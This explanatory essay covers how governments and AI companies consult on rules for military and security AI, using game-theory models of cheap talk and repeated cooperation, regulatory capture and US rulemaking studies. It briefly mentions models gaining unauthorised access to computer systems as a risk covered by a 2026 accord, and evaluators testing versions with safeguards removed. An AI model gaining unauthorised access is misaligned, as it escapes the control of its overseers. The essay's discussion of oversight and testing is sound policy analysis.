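# How governments and AI companies consult on rules for military and security AI when states are rivals

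## What is public-private dialogue on military and security AI, and who takes part?

In public-private dialogue on military and security AI, government officials and AI companies hold repeated, organised discussions about what the rules for such AI should be. Private companies build most of the advanced systems that armed forces, intelligence services and police now want. Officials can permit or forbid a use, but from outside a company they often cannot tell what a model does reliably, how it fails, or what a safeguard would cost. The companies know more about these things, but they also have a financial interest in what the rules say.

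Public-private dialogue is older than modern AI and comes from economic development. *Public-Private Dialogue* (Bettcher, Herzberg and Nadgrodkiewicz, 2015) describes it as "a structured, participatory, and inclusive approach to policymaking". One case in the paper is Cambodia's Government-Private Sector Forum, which began meeting in 2001 with the prime minister as chair. Eight working groups, each with one co-chair from government and one from business, drafted reforms. Every six months to a year, the forum held a televised session to adopt them or settle disputes.

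Talks about military AI are rarely so orderly, partly because much of the subject is secret. The Center for International Private Enterprise (CIPE), a US organisation that promotes public-private dialogue, uses the term broadly enough to cover them. According to its *Benefits, risks and lifespan of PPDs*, dialogue can be formal or informal, and participants may be a few company representatives or may include trade unions and civil society groups.

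### Dialogue, lobbying, bargaining and partnership

Officials and companies also meet for other reasons, and the differences are easiest to see side by side:

- **Dialogue:** officials drafting a rule on autonomous drones meet drone makers and model developers every few months and bring back a revised draft each time.
- **Lobbying:** a chip maker's representatives urge a minister to lift a limit on exports.
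- **Procurement bargaining:** a defence ministry and a developer argue over the terms of one contract, as the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did in 2026.
- **Public-private partnership:** a company builds and runs a ministry's data centre for twenty years, carries much of the risk, and earns fees that depend on how well the centre works.

The term "public-private partnership" has a settled meaning. The World Bank's *What is a PPP* uses it only for long-term contracts to provide a public asset or service, so a partnership can run for decades without any discussion of rules.

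Lobbying is harder to distinguish from dialogue. The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2024) from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, defines lobbying broadly as actions aimed at public officials, the media or a wider audience to promote the interests of those taking them. Much of what a company does inside a dialogue fits that description. The OECD treats lobbying as a legitimate source of information and sees the danger in covert or misleading evidence and in narrow access. In a dialogue, officials also respond, the parties meet again and, in the better versions, others are present to contradict them.

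The distinction between dialogue and procurement matters more for military AI. Where no law covers a use, a contract clause that one ministry and one developer agree in private can become the only practical limit on it. By negotiating the purchase, they are then in effect also making a rule.

### The uses at stake

Five groups of uses come up again and again.

Targeting and decision-support systems sift data and suggest what to strike or what to do next. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, cites Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to find targets. It also describes how Ukraine used tools from Palantir, an American data company, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson.

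*Autonomous weapons* can select and attack targets without a further human decision, but people disagree about which systems count. Carnegie India's *Charting the Global Dialogue on Military AI* (2024) summarises a closed discussion among officials, experts and industry representatives, in which participants gave Gospel as an example of the shift to autonomous weapons. Mishra and colleagues class it as a data-processing system, and if they are right, a rule on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

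Armies track enemy movements with much the same surveillance tools that a security service could use on its own population. The second use is more contentious at home, and mass domestic surveillance is one of the two things Anthropic refuses to let the US military do with Claude.

*Cyber operations.* A model that finds software flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Anthropic permits offensive cyber operations, weapons development and foreign-intelligence analysis, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an account of the litigation in the conservative outlet RedState.

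Few states can afford to train a leading AI model, so many will license one from abroad. Governments that control exports of chips and models therefore have a say in which other armed forces get the technology.

### Why one civilian model can serve all of these

Lawyers call technology with both civilian and military or security uses *dual-use*. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the European Union's export rules cover items, "including software and technology, that can be used for both civil and military purposes". They also aim to stop surveillance technology from being used to violate human rights.

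AI fits the category unusually well because of how developers now build it. Older AI systems each learned one task, such as recognising a type of vehicle. A foundation model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns general patterns from a very large body of data and is then adapted to a particular job. Adapting it may take only written instructions, or it may involve further training on military data and a connection to sensors or command software. A model that summarises contracts for a law firm needs little change to summarise intercepted messages. Mishra and colleagues note that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

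This makes the item itself a poor target for regulation, so a rule usually has to attach to the customer, the purpose or the safeguards. Developers control the safeguards. They train models to refuse certain requests and publish usage policies, their own rules on what customers may do. They can change both quickly. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models and later dropped their bans.

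### Who knows what, and who can do what

Companies now develop most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 from 2025, of which companies built 87, or 91.6%. Companies and universities together built five, and universities alone built one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba with 11. By country, the United States had 50 and China 30. The data come from Epoch AI, a research group that picks models by hand for being state of the art, historically significant or highly cited. The share therefore describes prominent models and does not measure how much of the software in weapons comes from each kind of builder.

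Developers also publish less than they used to. They released 80 of the 95 models without the training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest systems. To learn what such a model can do, where it fails, or how much a restriction would slow it down, officials have to ask the company or test the model.

Governments know which threats they face and how their forces operate, but they cannot share much of this with suppliers. They also have the legal authority to pass laws, license exports, and buy or decline to buy. The NYU Center on International Cooperation writes in *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* that "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes." That probably understates how much authority matters. A government can shut a supplier out of its defence business, and in China the law obliges companies to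 cooperate with state security organs on request. The brief is more convincing when it objects to talk of a single "private sector". A chip maker that wants foreign customers and a model developer that fears foreign competitors may give officials opposite advice on the same export rule.

Much of what governments know about threats concerns particular states. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, define a strategic rivalry as a relationship in which decision-makers have singled out another state as both a competitor and an enemy that poses an actual or potential military threat. France and Germany still compete for leadership in the European Union, but they are not rivals in this sense because neither has seen the other as a military danger since 1955. Other scholars identify rivalries by counting armed disputes within a set period. Colaresi and colleagues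 go by perception, so a rivalry can exist before any fighting.

In their cases, which include India and Pakistan, past conflict makes even harmless new events look threatening to each side. This bears directly on AI rules, because each side then expects the other to exploit any restraint. Rivals do sometimes cooperate, as when Peru and Ecuador negotiated a border compromise within a few years of their 1995 war. *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* (Echevarria, 2026) lists three current rivals of the United States: China, Russia and Iran.

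### The channels

Officials and companies exchange views through six main channels:

- **Written comments:** a ministry publishes a draft rule, and anyone, companies included, can send in evidence and objections before a deadline.
- **Advisory committees:** outsiders, often company staff among them, sit on a standing or temporary body that gives officials advice.
- **Closed negotiation:** officials and one or a few companies settle terms in private, usually over a contract or a joint statement.
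- **Testing agreements:** a developer lets government evaluators examine a model, in many cases before its public release.
- **Standards bodies:** engineers from companies and agencies agree on technical methods, such as how to measure a system's security, which buyers and regulators can later adopt.
- **International roundtables:** officials, companies, researchers and civil society groups from several countries meet under a neutral host.

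Testing agreements give officials the most direct view of a model. In the United States, the testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the body has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For now the new term covers the same technologies as the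 old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

In March 2024, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, a research body in Geneva, started the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics with Microsoft. The roundtable gives non-binding advice. Afina and Persi Paoli report in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that participants at its first meeting chose six priorities, including trust building and the human role in AI use.

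Governments often add and rearrange channels. In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The force has 120 days to make recommendations. The same month, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

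### From promise to contract to law

Any of these channels can produce rules that bind a company weakly or strongly. The rules can be grouped into three levels, which differ in who can enforce them and whom they cover.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise that no law enforces. The most recent large one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, whose signatories included Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that companies promised internal monitoring teams, independent outside assessments and board-level committees to receive the audit reports. The accord is "morally binding" by its own description, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and political displeasure. The reported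 terms cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and models gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, but none limits what armed forces may do with a model.

A **contract** binds only the parties who sign it, and either can go to court or walk away if the other breaks it. A limit that one developer secures therefore doesn't stop a competitor from selling without it. The American dispute centres on an "all lawful purposes" clause, which lets a government use an AI system for anything the law allows, whatever the company's usage policy says. Under that clause, the protection depends entirely on what the law prohibits.

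**Law** applies even to companies that never agreed to it, and courts can impose penalties. But it takes the longest to put in place, and for military AI much of it is missing. Mishra and colleagues found in November 2025 that no global agreement regulated military AI, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks.

Some arrangements fall between these levels. Testing agreements are signed documents, yet NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) calls them voluntary. An executive order binds federal agencies, but a later president can cancel it, as Trump did in 2025 with Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI.

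### The other parties

Legislators write the law, and pressure from them was one reason for the Super Intelligence Force. Courts decide what existing law permits. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from military contracts, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Company staff build the systems and can object to a use, or resign over it. The US Army has also appointed senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a new unit, Detachment 201, which makes it harder to say whether they represent industry or government. Smaller firms tend to be left out, although a drone start-up may know more about conditions at the front than any of the companies at a White House lunch. CIPE observes that a few large companies are easier to convene and more likely to present a common position,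 so officials under time pressure call them first.

When they are invited, civil society groups bring legal and humanitarian expertise and publicise issues that other participants would rather settle quietly. People living in war zones bear the consequences of targeting mistakes but hardly ever take part. Afina and Persi Paoli list states, armed forces, companies and civil society organisations among those who benefit from multi-party talks on military AI. For most civilians in war zones, civil society organisations are the only way into these talks.

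## How can regular consultation make rules more workable?

Regular talks can improve rules by giving officials access to what companies know and by giving both sides more reason to be honest, because each expects to meet the other again. Economists and political scientists have modelled both effects, mostly for civilian regulation.

### Two tests of a rule

A workable rule is feasible, meaning that companies can comply and officials can check that they have. It is also necessary, meaning that nothing else would prevent the harm it targets.

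A hypothetical rule might require developers to log every query that military users send to their models, keep the logs for five years and hand them to inspectors on request. The rule would be meant to let investigators reconstruct the advice users received from a model before an unlawful strike.

A developer's engineers would probably raise feasibility problems that a ministry's lawyers had missed. If the armed forces run the model on their own classified network, or on a drone with no connection, the queries never reach the developer, so the duty to log them would have to fall on the operator. "Query" is also vague once a model works as an agent, because one instruction from an officer may set off thousands of further calls to the model and to other software. An inspector who receives a log cannot see which entries are missing, so the engineers might suggest comparing the number of entries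 with the computing time used.

Officials are better placed to judge whether the rule is necessary, because they know whether the command system already keeps the same record and whether past investigations failed for lack of one. But the developer knows that the same question can get a different answer after an update, so a log that omits the model version would be of little use to an investigator. On this point, consultation makes the rule stricter. After a few rounds, the military operator might have to record only queries that feed into a decision to use force, along with the model version and settings, while an auditor checks the log for gaps. This rule would cover far fewer queries than the first draft but would probably record more of the information that matters.

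Officials can drop an unnecessary rule. The decision is harder when a rule is necessary but not yet feasible, because they can delay it, pay for the missing tools, or keep the model out of targeting until those tools exist. A company will usually want the delay, and a humanitarian group may well want the model kept out of targeting. Being unable to comply yet is therefore not by itself a reason to drop a rule.

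In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the political scientist John Scholz describes a California manufacturer that persuaded its local air-pollution agency to accept an alternative to the scrubber the law required. The firm argued that switching to a thicker oil would cut hydrocarbon emissions more, and the change saved it millions of dollars. Such bargains depend on trust. In one that Scholz investigated, the agency had to give tacit consent without knowing how accurate the firm's estimates were. The firm reported its progress in formal letters, which officials would discuss only unofficially, by phone.

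### Why a company's word is only partly informative

Economists call an estimate of that kind *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by giving it, it binds nobody and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can still learn from it.

Their model has one informed party, here a firm, and one decision-maker, here a regulator. Every version of the logging rule has a place on a scale from 0, the strictest, to 1, the loosest. The firm knows which point on the scale is the loosest rule that is still safe, while the regulator knows only that every point is equally likely. The regulator wants to set exactly that rule. The firm wants one that is looser by a fixed amount, its bias *b*, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the rule it gets and the rule it wanted, so doubling the distance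 quadruples the loss.

With no information, the regulator does best by setting 0.5, and the average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

When *b* is 0.1 and the loosest safe rule is 0.4, the firm wants a rule of 0.5. If the regulator believes whatever figure the firm reports, the firm reports 0.5. If the regulator expects this and subtracts 0.1 from every report, the firm reports 0.6. The firm therefore cannot credibly report a precise figure, because it would inflate any figure that the regulator trusted.

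Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the firm can say only "this needs a strict rule" or "a loose rule will do", depending on whether the true figure is below or above 0.3. If it says "strict", the regulator concludes that the figure lies between 0 and 0.3 and sets the rule at the midpoint, 0.15. If it says "loose", the regulator sets 0.65. A firm whose true figure is exactly 0.3 would like a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the messages. If the true figure is 0.25, the firm would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so it says "strict". If the true figure is 0.4, it would like 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "loose". Telling the truth is in the firm's interest in every case, and the average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.031.

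The line cannot be at 0.5, because the regulator would then set 0.25 or 0.75. A firm with a true figure of 0.45 that would like 0.55 would gain by falsely saying "loose", since 0.75 is closer to 0.55 than 0.25 is. The line has to move down until no firm near it gains by lying.

Similar reasoning limits the number of messages. In Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a game theory course at MIT, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, where *b* is the bias. At a bias of 0.1, each range is 0.4 wider than the last. Three ranges would take up more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale 1 long, so two is the maximum. At a bias of 0.01, each range is only 0.04 wider than the last, and at most seven fit. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one range fits.

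| Firm's bias (*b*) | Messages it can credibly send | Regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0.083 |

A company's concession that a use needs tight limits is more informative to officials than its assurance that loose limits will do, because the ranges are narrowest at the strict end. With a bias of 0.1, "strict" narrows the answer to a range of 0.3, while "loose" leaves a range of 0.7.

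The firm's lack of credibility also hurts the firm itself. At the same bias, its average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could commit to reporting the exact truth. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to accept an audit.

Talks can convey no information even when officials and companies have similar interests. If officials ignore what companies tell them, companies have no reason to choose their words with care, and if companies' words mean nothing, officials are right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it is always a possible outcome. The words are only a convention, and *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) points out that the sender could use the names of football teams instead.

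Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the 1982 paper, repaired errors in one proof and confirmed the theorem. Laboratory results fit the theory only roughly. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) reviews experiments with people and reports that less information passes when the two sides' preferences diverge, as expected in theory. But senders also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, according to the literature review in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026). Listeners sometimes trust a biased message too much and sometimes discount it too heavily. Real consultations may therefore carry more information than the table implies, though officials may not use it well.

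Officials can also learn more from a biased company by asking it to compare options. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller who only wants a sale cannot credibly tell a buyer that a product is good, but can credibly say which of two products is better. The comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains as well. Similarly, a developer has a reason to shade its answer when asked how strict logging should be, but not when asked which of two safeguards would catch more misuse, provided that both would burden it about equally. That condition is hard to meet, and Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, since a slight private preference for one option could determine the answer.

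### Why it helps to meet again

More talk within a single negotiation adds little. Krishna and Morgan, whose work Wolitzky also covers, devised a version in which the firm speaks and chance then decides whether it may speak again to add detail. With a bias of 0.1, the regulator's average squared error falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. A trusted mediator who passes messages between the two can do no better at that bias. The stronger case for regular meetings depends on what happens after one side takes advantage of the other.

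Scholz treats a regulator and a firm as players in a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both exploit. In a dialogue, a company cooperates when it reports its real costs and its model's failures, and exploits when it hides them. Officials cooperate when they use what they hear to fix the rule, and exploit when they use the company's frankness against it, for instance by penalising it for a flaw it volunteered.

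Suppose each side earns 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both exploit. A side that exploits a cooperative partner earns 5, and the partner earns 0. If they meet only once, each side earns more by exploiting, whatever the other does.

If they keep meeting, the outcome depends on how much the next round counts compared with the present one. Call this weight *w*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a single act of exploitation ends cooperation for good. The cheat then gains 2 in the present round, earning 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, earning 1 instead of 3. Together, the later rounds count for *w*/(1 − *w*) times as much as the present one. The losses match the gain when that ratio equals 1, so cooperation needs a weight of at least 0.5. The general formula for the minimum weight is (temptation − cooperation) / (temptation − mutual defection), which here is (5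 − 3) / (5 − 1).

The weight is how much a party values a payoff one round later, multiplied by how likely it thinks another round is. A fairly patient company might value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now. If it thinks the talks have a 50% chance of surviving to another round, the weight is 0.45. Honesty is then worth about 5.5 to the company over time and cheating about 5.8, so cooperation fails. If the same company puts the chance at 80%, the weight is 0.72, honesty is worth 10.7 and cheating 7.6, and cooperation holds. Doubt about whether talks will continue is part of why dialogue so often collapses where trust is low.

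Meeting more often helps too. If the weight of 0.45 applies to annual talks, holding them quarterly raises the weight from one meeting to the next to about 0.82, because the same impatience and risk of collapse are spread over four meetings. But this works only if each side can discover cheating by the next meeting. If a hidden flaw takes a year to come to light, quarterly meetings give the same protection as annual ones.

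Ending cooperation forever is also a poor threat for a ministry that needs the company's product. Scholz prefers *tit for tat*, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other side did in the previous round. This punishes cheating at once but lets talks recover from a lapse. It also deters cheating less, because a firm can cheat, take one round of punishment and start again. With these payoffs the threshold rises to 0.67, and a weight of 0.72 is still slightly above it.

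Scholz's own example is pollution control, and its illustrative figures come from two Californian cases. The threshold is also 0.5, and he puts a typical company's weight at 0.8, based on a 20% cost of capital. He could treat the next round as almost certain because a factory cannot avoid inspection while it stays in business. An AI company can leave voluntary talks, and a new government can abolish them, so cooperation is harder to sustain than in his example.

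### What improves on talk

Regular consultation improves rules most directly when it gives officials evidence they can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk, where a speaker can lie freely, from verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold evidence but not fake it. Disclosure can be far more informative. Suppose a developer has measured how often its model mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, and officials know that the test took place. A developer with a good result will disclose it. Officials will then take silence as a sign of a bad result, so a developer with a middling result will also disclose it to avoid looking like one of the worst. The same reasoning then applies to developers with worse results, until nearly all of them disclose.

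Consultation works only if officials know what evidence exists and what the company wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may get all the relevant information from interested parties even when they don't compete. Competition is generally not enough to inform a decision-maker who lacks that knowledge. Developers now publish so little that officials may first have to learn which tests a company runs.

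Someone also has to check that developers follow the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that governments alone are badly placed to audit leading developers, because the systems change fast and auditors need specialised skills and lasting access to confidential material. It also rejects a purely private system, and takes as its model financial auditing, where private firms examine the books while public authorities set and enforce the rules. For military uses, the auditors would also need security clearances, which would give the ministry some say over who they are.

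Consulting several companies can reveal more than consulting one. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica credit Milgrom and Roberts with the point that all checkable information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Rivals with opposed interests may meet that condition, but companies that all want the same looser rule do not, however many attend.

Competition between firms is less reliable where officials cannot check what the firms tell them. In theory, the regulator can get two firms to tell the truth by asking them the same question and imposing a rule both would hate if their answers differ. Wolitzky thinks such arrangements are fragile, and an honest mistake by either firm would trigger the punishment. He also describes Battaglini's alternative, which needs a rule with at least two parts and firms that lean in different directions. Each firm then reports only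 on the matter in which it has no stake. For example, a cloud provider might want looser rules on how long to store logs, and a drone maker might want looser rules on what a drone records in flight. If each understands both matters, officials should ask the drone maker about storage and the cloud provider about recording. This can still fail when the options are limited, because a firm may shade its answer on one matter to keep its favourite outcome on the other possible.

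Companies can also use a meeting to coordinate with one another. Dean imagines villagers who catch something only if they all hunt, and each privately knows how burdensome hunting would be for them. If they can't talk, nobody hunts, because each doubts that the others will. One round in which everyone says "yes" or "no" to hunting solves this, and nobody has a reason to lie. A shared format for reporting dangerous model failures may be a similar case, if it is worth adopting only when every developer adopts it.

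Officials could also let companies write their own rules within a limit instead of consulting them. In Wolitzky's version, the regulator promises in advance to accept any rule up to a cap. With a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.9 and the average squared error is about 0.009, far below the 0.031 under talk. For most values, though, the firm picks a rule that is 0.1 too loose. That may be tolerable for paperwork, but it is a bad choice when a loose rule means that a machine hits the wrong target.

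Regular contact can also lead to regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry rather than the public. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that the conditions in which officials and firms learn to cooperate also allow firms to capture officials. They cite a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that agencies were more likely to be cooperative when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from that industry. Much of this fits military AI, because there are few leading developers and some of their executives now hold posts in the US Army. Whether companies actually use such closeness to weaken the rules is an empirical question.

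The usual remedies, such as rotating staff, also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose *tripartism*, in which a public interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a full third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in their negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. A firm that wants to cheat safely must then win over the group as well as the officials, for no greater gain. If several groups hold these rights, the firm must win over all of them. Groups also compete for this role, so one that grows too comfortable with the firm can lose it.

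Officials who care about a company's costs may stop demanding extra measures that achieve little, which Ayres and Braithwaite count as a gain. In their view, the harm comes when officials keep cooperating with a company that cheats. Tripartism therefore does not aim to remove all sympathy for the company.

The third party can also cause trouble, since a zealous group may insist on maximum enforcement even when the firm is cooperating, which would give companies less reason to be frank. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a 1991 study by Scholz of workplace safety in 34 US states, which found that enforcement worked less well where workers were more involved. They doubt involvement was the cause, since Scholz measured it by counting complaints, and poor enforcement can also produce complaints. They also think exclusion makes groups more rigid, because a group that doubts it will have another chance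 takes the toughest outcome it can get. This is plausible, but they offer their case for tripartism as theory and call for practical trials.

Two limits of tripartism matter for military AI. Ayres and Braithwaite designed it for enforcing rules that are already settled, and they warn that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones. They also expect tripartism to fail where the weaker party lacks information and power of its own. Because of military secrecy, a ministry would have to give a few representatives security clearances and pay for independent technical advice, so it would be choosing and funding its own critics.

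### What the models leave out

Two assumptions of the cheap-talk model don't hold well for AI. The first is that the firm knows the right answer, but developers are often unsure how their AI systems will behave in unfamiliar conditions, and the armed forces, who see them in use, hold much of the missing evidence. So the ministry also has private information, and may have reasons to slant what it shares. The second is that the regulator knows the size of the firm's bias, which is hard to measure and can change with a new contract.

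The model also treats a rule that is too loose as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount. In warfare, a rule that is too strict may waste money or give up a military advantage, while one that is too loose may lead to civilian deaths. A regulator who considered civilian deaths worse would set stricter rules than 0.15 and 0.65, and the firm's messages would change in response.

The regulator is not neutral either, since a defence ministry that writes rules for AI is often also a customer for it. In Scholz's basic model, the agency cares only about benefits to society minus the cost of enforcement, and he leaves out the politics of making rules. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) comes closer to the defence ministry's situation, with a game in which regulators benefit when people adopt AI and outside commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. But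 users in that game can refuse the system, which people under surveillance or in a war zone cannot do.

The models also contain no rival state. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the loosest safe rule stays the same whatever anyone else does. When states are rivals, officials may think the right rule depends on what the other state permits. A company can then argue for looser limits on that basis, without making any claim about its own AI model.

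## Do companies use consultation to weaken the rules?

Companies do use consultation to weaken rules, and some of the best-known studies of American rulemaking suggest that they often succeed. But officials also loosen rules because a company has found a real mistake. The two cases look much the same from outside, since in both a company objects and the next draft requires less of it. Researchers have therefore found it easier to measure business influence than to show that it harmed the public.

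### What capture means and how it happens

In its narrow sense, "regulatory capture" means that officials come to serve an industry instead of the public, but some writers use the term more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on technology regulation, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a company that points out an arithmetical error in a draft rule has captured the regulator. The narrower definition is more useful, but capture in that sense is harder to prove. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule can match one group's preferences without capture.

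A company can capture regulators without bribery by influencing which problems they work on. If a ministry spends a year designing a voluntary security standard with developers, it may never consider whether a model should help choose targets. A company can also supply most of the technical information, in such volume that less wealthy participants cannot keep up. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture".

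Staff who move between firm and agency bring their assumptions with them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, repeats Senator Elizabeth Warren's example that three of the four most recent Treasury secretaries under Democratic presidents at the time had worked with the bank Citigroup before or after holding office, and the fourth had turned down a senior job there. The same concern applies to the AI company executives who now hold US Army posts. An official may also be flattered when a famous chief executive phones him for advice or invites him to see an unreleased model, and may start to treat the company's problems as his own without noticing.

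In 2024, before the recent surge in lobbying, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Such interviews can show which routes to capture experts worry about, but not how often officials give in to companies. Later writers have mostly explained why the risk is high. *Law Proofing the Future* attributes it to fast technical change, companies that know more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Military AI involves all three, as well as secrecy.

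Capture can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, and AI companies are not the only groups that might attempt it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract lawyers, teachers, healthcare providers and media companies whose income AI threatens. They might want rules that are too strict. In defence, an established arms maker might favour an expensive certification scheme because drone start-ups could not afford it.

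### What studies of rulemaking have found

American agencies generally have to consider written comments on a draft rule before issuing the final version, so researchers can compare what people asked for with what they got.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business interests sent more than 57% of the comments, and public interest groups sent 6%. Business commenters had an important influence on the content of the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments.

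The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews many rules before agencies issue them. This later stage is less public, and interest groups can lobby here too. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

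Neither result shows whether the changes were bad. Even officials who care only about the public could accept changes from a business group that has read a draft more closely than anyone else. Business groups may also choose to lobby where they expect to win, which would make their influence look greater than it is.

Other researchers have found less influence. Tran and colleagues review studies that used software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules and found weak links at best. They also describe Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text didn't change. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they do this to build a record that will survive a lawsuit. A company that an agency cites often in its explanation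 of a rule may therefore have had little influence on the rule.

Tran and colleagues then looked at whether companies swamp officials with technical material on AI specifically. They gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests for views and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. About half of the company comments cited the company's own work, which was not unusual. But when companies cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

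This is evidence against one form of information capture, but another remains possible. A company that cites few sources may be asking officials to take its word, and unsourced claims are harder to check. Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether the comments changed anything. They note that companies have a large advantage in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress, none of which appears in a public file of comments.

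Agencies also seem to consider which groups sign a submission together. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that they respond most to coalitions that include different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*.

#### Negotiated rulemaking

Some American agencies have gone further than inviting comments. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency brings the affected parties together before drafting a rule, and they try to agree on a text. Congress endorsed the method in 1990. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, since a party that helped write a rule should have less reason to sue over it.

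Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested whether negotiating rules saved time and reduced lawsuits at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Negotiation took at least as long as the ordinary process. Opponents challenged 6 of the 12 negotiated rules in court, while only about a quarter of all EPA rules face a challenge, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998). Coglianese thought negotiation added new things to fight about and gave participants unrealistic hopes.

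Twelve rules is a small sample. If negotiated rules had the same one-in-four chance of being challenged as other rules, six or more of the twelve would still be challenged about one time in twenty. The agency may also have chosen to negotiate rules that were already contentious.

Philip Harter, an advocate of the method, disputed the findings. Other critics questioned how Coglianese had made the comparison, and objected that it covered only time and lawsuits, when negotiation might also help the parties write a better rule or understand it better afterwards. Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had not supported his criticisms and that the method's promises remained unfulfilled. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* records continuing doubts about whether the method saves time or reduces litigation.

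Coglianese advised agencies to use forms of participation that do not depend on consensus. Even if one doubts his figures, the advice seems sound for military AI. It lets a ministry consult companies without giving each one a veto, so the ministry can still decide against all of them.

### What AI companies spend

AI companies also reach officials through lobbyists and election campaigns, and they now spend much more on both.

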